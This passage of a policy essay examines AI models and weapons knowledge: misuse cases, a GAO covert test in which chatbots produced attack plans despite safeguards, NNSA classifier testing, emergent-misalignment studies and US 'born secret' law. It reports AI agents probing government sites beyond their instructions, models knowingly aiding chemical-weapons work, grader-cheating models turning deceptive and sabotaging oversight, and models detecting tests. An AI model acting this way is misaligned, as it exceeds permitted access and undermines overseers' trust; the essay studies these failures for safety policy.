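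The filters blocked less in the other cases. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter didn't block it, because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead with little interference. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic power, while these researchers were designing new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

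Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent biological threat. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Nobody outside these projects can tell whether anyone set a harmful goal, or who did. The scientists may not know either. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Several of the projects that Anthropic describes had state support, so a government could consider the work authorised use while the company whose model it runs on considers it misuse.

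*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because capable attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The misuse report concludes that a filter can't reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biology abilities is to verify who the users are. A weapons laboratory already does this, but a company that trains a model on its own biological data and sells access would have to start.

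The scientists brought their own training and laboratories to these projects, and the bird flu group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic found the same in its cases on conventional weapons, where people used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and understood. A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. A model trained on decades of failed tests would probably answer that kind of question much better.

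### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. They used two models to plan a bombing with conventional explosives and two to plan an attack on the power grid. None of the scenarios involved a CBRN weapon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each model took less than 12 hours to supply information an attacker could use, although its safeguards intervened during the test.

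According to GAO, the models assembled existing information into a plan within hours, which might otherwise take weeks or months. Its investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers that the models had overlooked, and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

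The developers mainly disputed how much the models had contributed. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without a model and therefore hadn't measured uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The complaint is reasonable, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results don't support a ranking of the four models.

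The companies also said their products had improved. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had led to 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that the paid American accounts GAO had used count as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

The test is better evidence on who could have stopped the user. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes a discussion between GAO and one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. About a third of the prompts produced harmless answers, another third were refused, and many of the rest led the model to suggest something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators still got what they wanted. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended.

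The same failure rate would matter more for a model trained on restricted data. When a safeguard failed in GAO's test, the user only got public information faster. A user who got past the safeguards on a model trained on restricted data might learn something they could not have found by searching, so one success in 300 attempts could be enough.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents searching public data on federal websites went beyond what people had asked of them, though officials said no non-public information was exposed. An agent trained on restricted data would carry secrets in its weights and could release them in one careless message. The best protection is probably to limit what the agent can reach, for example by requiring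 a person to approve anything it sends outside the laboratory.

Some conduct falls between misuse and a model acting on its own. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operating a computer, the models in some instances knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons. Anthropic classed this as susceptibility to misuse because the harmful goal came from the user. But "knowingly" implies that the models recognised the goal and helped anyway, so their own conduct was also at fault.

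People can also hand over a decision on purpose. Anthropic's misuse report describes developers in Russia who were building a swarm of attack drones, designed so that an onboard model could select targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. In such a system, the software makes each decision in pursuit of a goal the developers set. Because the developers chose not to require human approval, it seems right to hold them responsible for the results.

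### Whether dangerous training material changes conduct

Training on dangerous material might change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. This worry comes largely from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity. The team called this emergent misalignment.

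How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better guide.

The control groups are the most useful part of the experiment for judging weapons data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the answers looked like an attempt to harm the user.

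A laboratory's record of a failed test is an accurate account by someone who was trying to fix a problem, so it resembles the teaching examples more than the hidden security holes. Continued pretraining on such records therefore seems unlikely to make a model malicious, although nobody has published a test of this. Fine-tuning a model on examples of helping with any request, however harmful, looks riskier.

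Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same contrast between good and bad answers in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, and correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

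Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to toxic characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models improved. This suggests that training on bad advice strengthens what a model has already learned about the sort of character who would give it. For a model misaligned by training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely.

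Most of these examples were synthetic. When models were fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is mildly reassuring about a laboratory's archive, which is mostly written by people.

Later studies differ on which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment and found the effect in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same size as the largest version of Chandler, showed the effect in one of two runs.

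They also found that the models generally learned the coding task before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A laboratory that wants its model to learn an archive thoroughly might be reluctant to stop early.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning changed it. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. A model with 14 billion weights changed the most, and one with 27 billion hardly changed. The two studies used different test questions and mostly different training data, which may explain the disagreement.

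Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including harmful answers about CBRN. If r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards, their measure is

shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. A model that went from 2% bad answers to 10% would score about 0.08. Answers on CBRN shifted the least overall. The most affected model averaged 0.176 across the datasets, and none of the others exceeded 0.08. On deception, seven of the eight models scored above 0.3. Refusals on CBRN may be harder to remove than other good behaviour.

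This result is about how other kinds of bad training affect a model's answers on weapons. It does not show how training on weapons data would affect a model's conduct, and no published study of emergent misalignment is known to have trained a model on such data, whether secret or public.

Carefully selecting pretraining data does not seem to stop fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pretraining data, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A developer that filters its pretraining data would still have to check any data a laboratory adds later.

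Refusal tests can also miss the effects of earlier training on harmful data. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 harmful answers and then taught them to refuse. On a standard test, these models refused about as reliably as models that had received only the safety training. When the team then gave both groups the same new harmful examples, the models previously trained on harmful answers relapsed faster.

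Knowing a dangerous subject can also improve a model's conduct. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more of the hazardous knowledge. Dangerous and harmless questions often use the same vocabulary, and a model that understands the subject is presumably better at telling them apart.

Most of these experiments measured only what a model writes in answer to a question. Writing in favour of eradicating humanity does not show that a model would carry out a plan to do so. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing how a model acts when they examined models that had learned to cheat the grader while training on real coding tasks. These models did not become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A laboratory that uses reinforcement learning should therefore worry about a poor grader at least as much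 as about the content of its training documents.

### What a model still needs, and who is responsible

A model can cause physical harm only through people who act on its output or machines it can control. Even Aires Tide, which is not a weapon, took teams of engineers, two supercomputers and an eight-ton printer. A model trying to make a CBRN weapon would also need the materials and practical skill that human groups struggle to obtain. To get them, it would have to hire or deceive people, any of whom might become suspicious.

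The model would need much less help if people had already connected it to dangerous equipment, as the drone developers intended to do. It would also need little help to damage the laboratory itself. With only an email account and a colleague who doesn't check its work, it could leave faults off a list or send a secret page to a supplier.

In authorised use, the government that orders a weapon and the officials who approve its design are responsible for it, even if a machine is called the principal designer. They are also responsible for any fault in the design, because they decided how much checking was enough.

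When someone misuses a model, the person who set the harmful goal bears most of the responsibility. Some also falls on anyone who let that person get access to the model or its weights, and on a developer that could have foreseen the misuse but failed to take reasonable precautions. The developer's share depends on how much the model added to what the person could already do, which is why the dispute over GAO's missing comparison group matters.

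Overreach involves no bad motive, so it makes more sense to ask who gave the agent its permissions. An engineer who wants prices for brackets can't be expected to foresee that the agent will attach a secret page, but the laboratory decided to connect a model trained on secrets to outside email.

A court cannot usefully punish a model that pursues a harmful goal of its own, so responsibility falls on the people who trained, tested and relied on it. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they could have discovered the tendency beforehand. Restricted data makes that discovery less likely, because few people outside the laboratory have the clearance to examine the data or question the model.

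## What government testing can show

People who already know a weapons secret are best able to judge whether a model knows it, but secrecy rules stop them from publishing their questions or the correct answers. Even publishing their marks can reveal a secret. If a model gives three different answers to the same question and the laboratory announces that only the last was right, anyone who sees the answers learns the secret.

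Testers therefore question a copy of the model on a computer approved for classified work, and officials decide what information can be released. A total score reveals much less than the mark for a single question. If a model gets 61 of 200 questions right, that figure tells an outsider almost nothing about any particular answer, so an agency could publish a fair amount about a test while keeping the questions secret.

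### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA's specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which means they tried to make it fail as an attacker would. In November 2024, Axios reported that the pilot would run until February 2025 and would include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

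A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told the Department of Energy to seek, within 120 days, a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. According to the department's *AI* page, NNSA now leads this testing on behalf of the whole US government.

NNSA's list of warning signs, which came out of the first year of testing, is meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified. Because it was written for people without security clearances, it presumably leaves out any warning sign that would itself reveal classified information.

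The filter that Anthropic built from the list is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. To test it, Anthropic needed conversations already labelled as harmful or harmless. NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts, meaning invented ones. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the results against the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

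Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In the test, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures may be too favourable. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, and the company does not say whether it kept a separate set for the final test. The prompts were also based on NNSA's examples, so they can't reveal a danger that NNSA overlooked.

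More importantly, the figures measure only how well the classifier recognises questions about weapons. NNSA's specialists spent a year testing how well Claude would answer such questions, but Anthropic withheld the results.

The arrangement also depends on politics. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump directed federal agencies in early 2026 to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. It is unclear whether NNSA has tested any Claude model since.

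### How much zero false alarms proves

A score of no false alarms means more if the classifier had to get through 10,000 harmless prompts than if it had to get through ten. Anthropic has not published the number, but it follows from the other figures. The classifier's only mistakes were missed weapons queries. So the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong must be the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that it missed. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

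0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

and about 27% of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. With exactly 300 prompts, 81 would have been harmless.

Now suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless prompts. The chance that it gets through n of them without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run is the solution of

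(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 81, p comes to about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out some 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations of the same kind. To get the ceiling down to one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single mistake.

The true rate may be far lower than the ceiling, but the gap matters because real attempts to get help with a weapon are rare. If 20 dangerous conversations were mixed with a million harmless ones, the classifier would catch about 19, and reviewers might have to find those 19 among tens of thousands of false alarms.

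The classifier did raise false alarms once it was running on real conversations. Events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and it wrongly flagged some of those discussions. Anthropic's system then summarises several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it identified these as discussions of the news. The company has not said how many false alarms there were.

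The miss rate is also uncertain, because about 11 misses among some 219 weapons queries are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%. Anyone who asked a long series of such questions would probably trigger the classifier at least once, which is useful in a system meant to alert reviewers. But Anthropic at first ran it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic, so it couldn't flag conversations in the rest.

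Anthropic also mentions that the classifier was tested by accident when some of the company's red teamers, who did not know it was running, sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts. The classifier flagged them. That is encouraging, but such prompts are easier to catch than ones written to look like homework.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". Her argument, which she made to WIRED in October 2025, starts from the point that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, NNSA's specialists could not have got any out of it, however good or bad their questions were. A clean result may then show only that the secrets were absent.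 It would not show that the questions were thorough. In her view, a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge falls well short of a real nuclear safeguard. (She also objects to companies getting access to secret data at all, which is a question of control.)

The central step is easy to state as probability. For a model that contains no secrets, thorough and weak questioning lead to the same outcome:

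Pr(clean result | thorough questions) = Pr(clean result | weak questions) = 1

When there is nothing to detect, this result is equally likely whether or not the questions work, so it gives no reason to change one's opinion of them.

Her premise is probably right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Nothing in that description suggests that the data included classified material. However, outsiders can't inspect the private datasets, and secrets sometimes leak onto the internet.

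Testing a model that has never seen a secret document is worthwhile, and AI Now's summary goes too far in calling the classifier moot. The main reason is that a public model is dangerous to the extent that it can help without secrets. Dobson and Selden designed a credible weapon from library sources, but they needed someone with clearance to tell them it was credible. If a model combined public facts and arrived at something secret, a tester without clearance might not notice. Only people like NNSA's specialists can look for this.

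But this reply works only if the questions were good, and Khlaaf says a clean result can't establish that. NNSA would need other evidence that its specialists ask the right questions, and none is public. A result for Claude 3 Sonnet would also be weak evidence about the far stronger models Anthropic has released since.

A model trained on weapons secrets changes the calculation. Suppose thorough questioning would expose the secrets 90% of the time and weak questioning only 30%. A clean result then has a probability of 10% if the questions were thorough and 70% if they were weak, so it is seven times as likely with weak questions. A laboratory that trained a model on its archive and got a clean result should therefore suspect the test. (The model might also have learned little from the archive, or refused to answer.)

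The laboratory knows what went into the model, so it can also check its test in a way that NNSA could not with Claude. It could add a hundred pages of invented facts, such as false canteen menus, to the training data and have examiners who have never seen those pages question the model. Suppose the model can complete 80 of the pages from their opening lines, but the examiners uncover only 12 of those 80. They have missed 68 pages that the model could complete. This would give the laboratory a measured miss rate for the test, though the rate for real pages might differ because a model may memorize an odd passage more easily than an ordinary one.

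### What the companies publish

AI companies publish much more about biological tests than about nuclear ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a document that describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release, is more than 200 pages long. Its table of contents lists a detailed section on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear or radiological weapons.

In the chemical and biological section, experts rated the model's help to them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. On a virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic acknowledges that the model made scaling errors of an order of magnitude.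 The company also plans to drop one of its DNA tests because the results may not show whether the designs would work.

Readers can argue with results like these. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the weapons tests for Anthropic's November models and complained that the company had not made clear what higher score would have crossed its next threshold for biology. Outsiders can't examine the nuclear tests in this way because no scores have been published.

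The November launch followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) singles out safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers, but not NNSA. NNSA may still have tested the model without either side announcing it. Anthropic also published its broader assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), with redactions.

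OpenAI likewise emphasises other fields. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains the company's framework for dangerous capabilities by naming biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biological and chemical risk, which Notebookcheck takes to mean that the model can't yet create a new deadly virus or chemical threat entirely on its own.

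Google's most relevant disclosure is its May 2026 agreement to classified testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreement builds on earlier voluntary ones. The centre says it will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the government has not disclosed the agreements' details. Outsiders who want to compare the companies mostly have to rely on what the companies write. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it judges how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

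The companies have some good reasons for saying less about nuclear tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on AI and nuclear threats can spread hazardous information or draw attention to a danger, so it releases material only after experts have reviewed it. It also argues that nuclear materials and facilities, unlike biology and cybersecurity, already have physical barriers and mature security that substantially reduce the risk from AI.

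These reasons justify keeping the questions secret, but they don't explain why a company can't say that a model's nuclear knowledge was tested, how long the test lasted and whether the result led to any changes. Withholding these facts matters less for a public model, since guards and fences protect nuclear material whatever the model knows. It would matter more for a model trained on a weapons archive, because the laboratory has to protect the knowledge itself.

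### Testing a model trained on restricted data

A weapons laboratory wants its own model to do well on weapons questions, so a high score is not a sign of failure. The test has to measure how much of that score comes from the restricted data. The obvious way is to compare the model before and after training on that data, using the same questions and tools. This would be easy to arrange for Chandler, because its starting weights are public and the laboratories could run both versions on a classified machine.

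Suppose examiners ask both versions the same 200 questions. The trained model gets 38 right that the original got wrong, and gets 8 wrong that the original got right. If the training made no real difference, those 46 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 8 would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tests.

A clear improvement would not prove that the secrets caused it, since training on even false biology raised some scores in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The laboratory should therefore train another copy of the model on a similar amount of unclassified technical text. If that copy improves just as much, the secret content probably added little that the test questions could measure.

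The examiners also need a version of each model that does not refuse to answer. Refusals lowered the scores in several of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, so the company ran those tests on an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic does not say whether NNSA had such a version of Claude. Without one, a low score could be due to refusals, as gpt-oss's score of zero on biological threats was.

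Newer models can also recognise that someone is testing them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A specialist who asks about warheads all week is unlikely to pass for an ordinary user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Examiners could look for signs that a model behaves differently when tested by mixing their questions into routine work and checking whether its answers change.

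Finding independent examiners may be harder than designing the test. NNSA was examining another organisation's product when it questioned Claude, but it pays for Chandler and its laboratories train it. NNSA also leads the government's nuclear testing of AI models. Most people who know enough to write the questions work at those laboratories. Retired weapons designers who still hold clearances could write some of them. Cleared auditors from outside NNSA could choose the final set and mark the answers. GAO, for example, reports to Congress and not to the agencies it audits.

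The examiners would then need a way to tell outsiders what they found. They could publish the number of questions and examiners, the hours they spent, whether they had a version of the model that did not refuse, and how many of the invented pages they uncovered. They could also give the improvement over the original model in broad bands, or use a scale like Anthropic's. Publishing a median rating of 2 for nuclear help would not reveal any questions or answers. But a foreign intelligence service might learn from a very high rating which model is worth stealing, so the examiners might have to give that figure only to cleared people outside the agency, such as members of the relevant congressional committees.

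They should also write down before the test what result would keep the model out of use, and at least make public that they have done so. Otherwise, the agency that wants the model can wait until it has seen the score to decide what counts as too dangerous.

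## When the law treats a model's knowledge as secret

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons can be legally secret even if the government had no part in producing it. The Act could therefore matter for a model that was never trained on classified documents, as well as for one that a weapons laboratory has trained on its archive. No court has yet applied the Act to an AI model.

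### What the Act covers

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, and on using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified. Without that exception, the definition would cover most of what a power plant engineer knows. The engineer is legally safe because the Code requires the government to declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk, and the government has declassified a great deal.

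The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced the data or what sources they used. Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but on the "born secret" reading of the Act, a weapon design is Restricted Data from the moment anyone works it out. The lawyer James Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, called this a unique theory because the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or that it leaked.

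Energy Department regulations allow the department to classify information that private parties generate, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. This suggests that a private person's design is not Restricted Data until one of those two officials classifies it. The department might reply that the written decision only confirms a status the design already had under the Atomic Energy Act.

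The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets out two offences. A person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Disclosing it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used for either purpose carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. Both offences apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully. Under the next section, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person has the same intent as in the first offence.

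The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. The U.S. Code allows an injunction against anyone who has broken the Act or "is about to" do so. For a company that plans to release a model's weights, this power probably matters more than the threat of prison, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government used the injunction power against a magazine in 1979. The Progressive, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, had asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted. He worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates without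 ever seeing a classified weapons document, though someone may have let a secret slip in conversation.

In February 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He relied on written statements from both sides' experts and did not hear the experts cross-examined.

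The government admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Warren agreed in his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type the United States used. Morland had needed the skill to ask the right questions and to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

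Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equations for a chain reaction, a mistake that no nuclear physicist spotted for about a year. By the same reasoning, a model trained on a laboratory's records of failed tests could save a country time even if it supplied no complete design.

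Courts rarely allow prior restraint, in which the government stops a publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren pointed out that those papers were historical and that no specific statute had covered them. He compared Morland's article to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had recognised as an exception in 1931.

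Warren also weighed wrongly silencing the magazine, which would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, against wrongly allowing publication, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The weakness of this argument is that it would justify a ban whenever the feared outcome is terrible enough, however unlikely. Warren did not estimate how likely annihilation was, and the government had claimed only that publication would make it easier for more countries to get the bomb, or to get it sooner.

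The secret came out while the injunction was in force. The magazine's side discovered that two reports with detailed design information had been on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by accident, and Warren ruled that this had not put them in the public domain. According to MTSU's encyclopedia article *United States v. Progressive Inc*, one of Warren's later opinions was classified, so the defendants were not allowed to read it.

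In April, before that ruling on the library reports, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain, among other things, that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent another senator a letter containing his own design. The department classified that letter too, but the Madison Press Connection published it on 16 September.

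The government dropped the case the next day. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 without ruling on whether Warren had been right. The Progressive published the article in November, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

The main authority on born secrets is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no other court has to follow. It leaves open whether the government may constitutionally own a private person's idea in this way, and whether public facts become Restricted Data when someone combines them. Few later cases have helped settle these questions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, notes that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare. One reason is that a public trial may reveal more secrets than the leak did.

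### From an article to a model

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, think the Act may well apply to language models. They argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. Morland and the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips did much the same with public sources. Zhang and Henderson also argue that an open-weight model's weights could be born secret if the public can get nuclear information out of them.

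Their claim about outputs is the stronger of the two, because an output is text, as Morland's article was. Although the Act defines "person" broadly enough to include companies and foreign governments, a model cannot be the defendant because it has no legal existence of its own. The most likely defendant is the company that runs the model and sends its answers to users. A user who asks out of curiosity and gets a secret answer commits no crime by receiving it, but might commit one by posting it online.

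The answer could also be wrong, but the government doesn't necessarily treat a flawed design as harmless. The department classified Hansen's design even though it was not as good as Morland's. A developer can't tell a secret answer from a plausible mistake without asking someone who knows the secret.

#### Whether weights are information

The Act's ban covers any document, plan, "model", instrument or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. In 1954, "model" meant a physical object that an engineer made out of wood or metal. The wording doesn't require the item to be readable by a person. A secret page is still secret after someone has put it into code, and if an AI model can reproduce the page, its weights contain it in much the same way.

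When a model works out a secret rather than recalling it, it is harder to say whether the weights contain that secret. The weights of a model that can multiply encode how to do arithmetic, but not every product the model could compute. If the ability to derive a secret were enough to make something Restricted Data, the category would also include a physics library with a good physicist in it.

A court would also need to decide how reliably the model must produce the secret. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible answers to a question about a weapon, and an informed outsider could only pick one at random. A model that picks the right answer half the time has narrowed things down by

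log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 9 bits

out of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify it. A model that is right one time in 1,000 has added nothing, even though it will eventually print the secret if someone asks often enough. Somewhere in between, it becomes reasonable to say that the weights incorporate the answer. No court or agency has said where, and the calculation can't distinguish a model that remembers from one that reasons.

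Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. This distinction would be hard to apply because the same weights also hold everything else the model has learned. In practice, the government would have to treat all the weights as secret or none of them.

They also suggest that if a developer can stop a model from giving out secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs are born secret, and not the model itself. This would favour companies that keep their weights private and filter the answers. But a filter doesn't change the weights, only who can get at the information in them. The distinction therefore fits the ban on communication better than the definition of Restricted Data.

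#### Whether releasing weights is communication

Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating. Putting weights on a website for anyone to download looks very similar. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and ask it for the secret, which weakens a developer's objection that nobody can learn anything by reading a list of numbers. The objection is stronger when the model needs a lot of help to reach the secret, such as further training or a long series of expert questions. Then the person who supplies that help has arguably produced the secret, using a tool the developer supplied.

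#### What the developer had reason to believe

Few AI companies want to injure the United States, so a case would probably depend on the "reason to believe" standard. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as assuming that the standard was met once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They add that companies have made it easier for the government to meet the standard by warning publicly about CBRN risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it thought such risks were getting substantially closer.

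A general warning seems like weak evidence about a particular model. The Progressive's editors knew much more, because department officials had told them by telephone and in person, before the government sued, that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. An AI company would be in a similar position if it received the same message about its model and released the weights anyway, but not if it had only published a blog post expressing concern, since it would have no way to know which facts are secret.

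Treating such warnings as proof of guilt would also give companies a reason to test their models less and keep quiet about what they found. But a company that had let NNSA examine its model and received no objection could use that in its defence.

### Whether free speech law protects the model

The First Amendment to the US Constitution might protect a model's release even if the Act forbids it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people don't read. In a 1999 case about encryption software, an appeals court protected a researcher's readable source code but did not extend that protection to object code, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

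Mark and Scher think a model's outputs are probably protected as the speech of the person who uses the model. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing weights than stop a user from publishing what the model wrote. A judge may find it hard to treat weights and outputs differently, because the government would want to suppress the weights only for the text they can produce. No court has yet decided the question, and Mark and Scher's view of weights suits their policy of restricting dangerous models.

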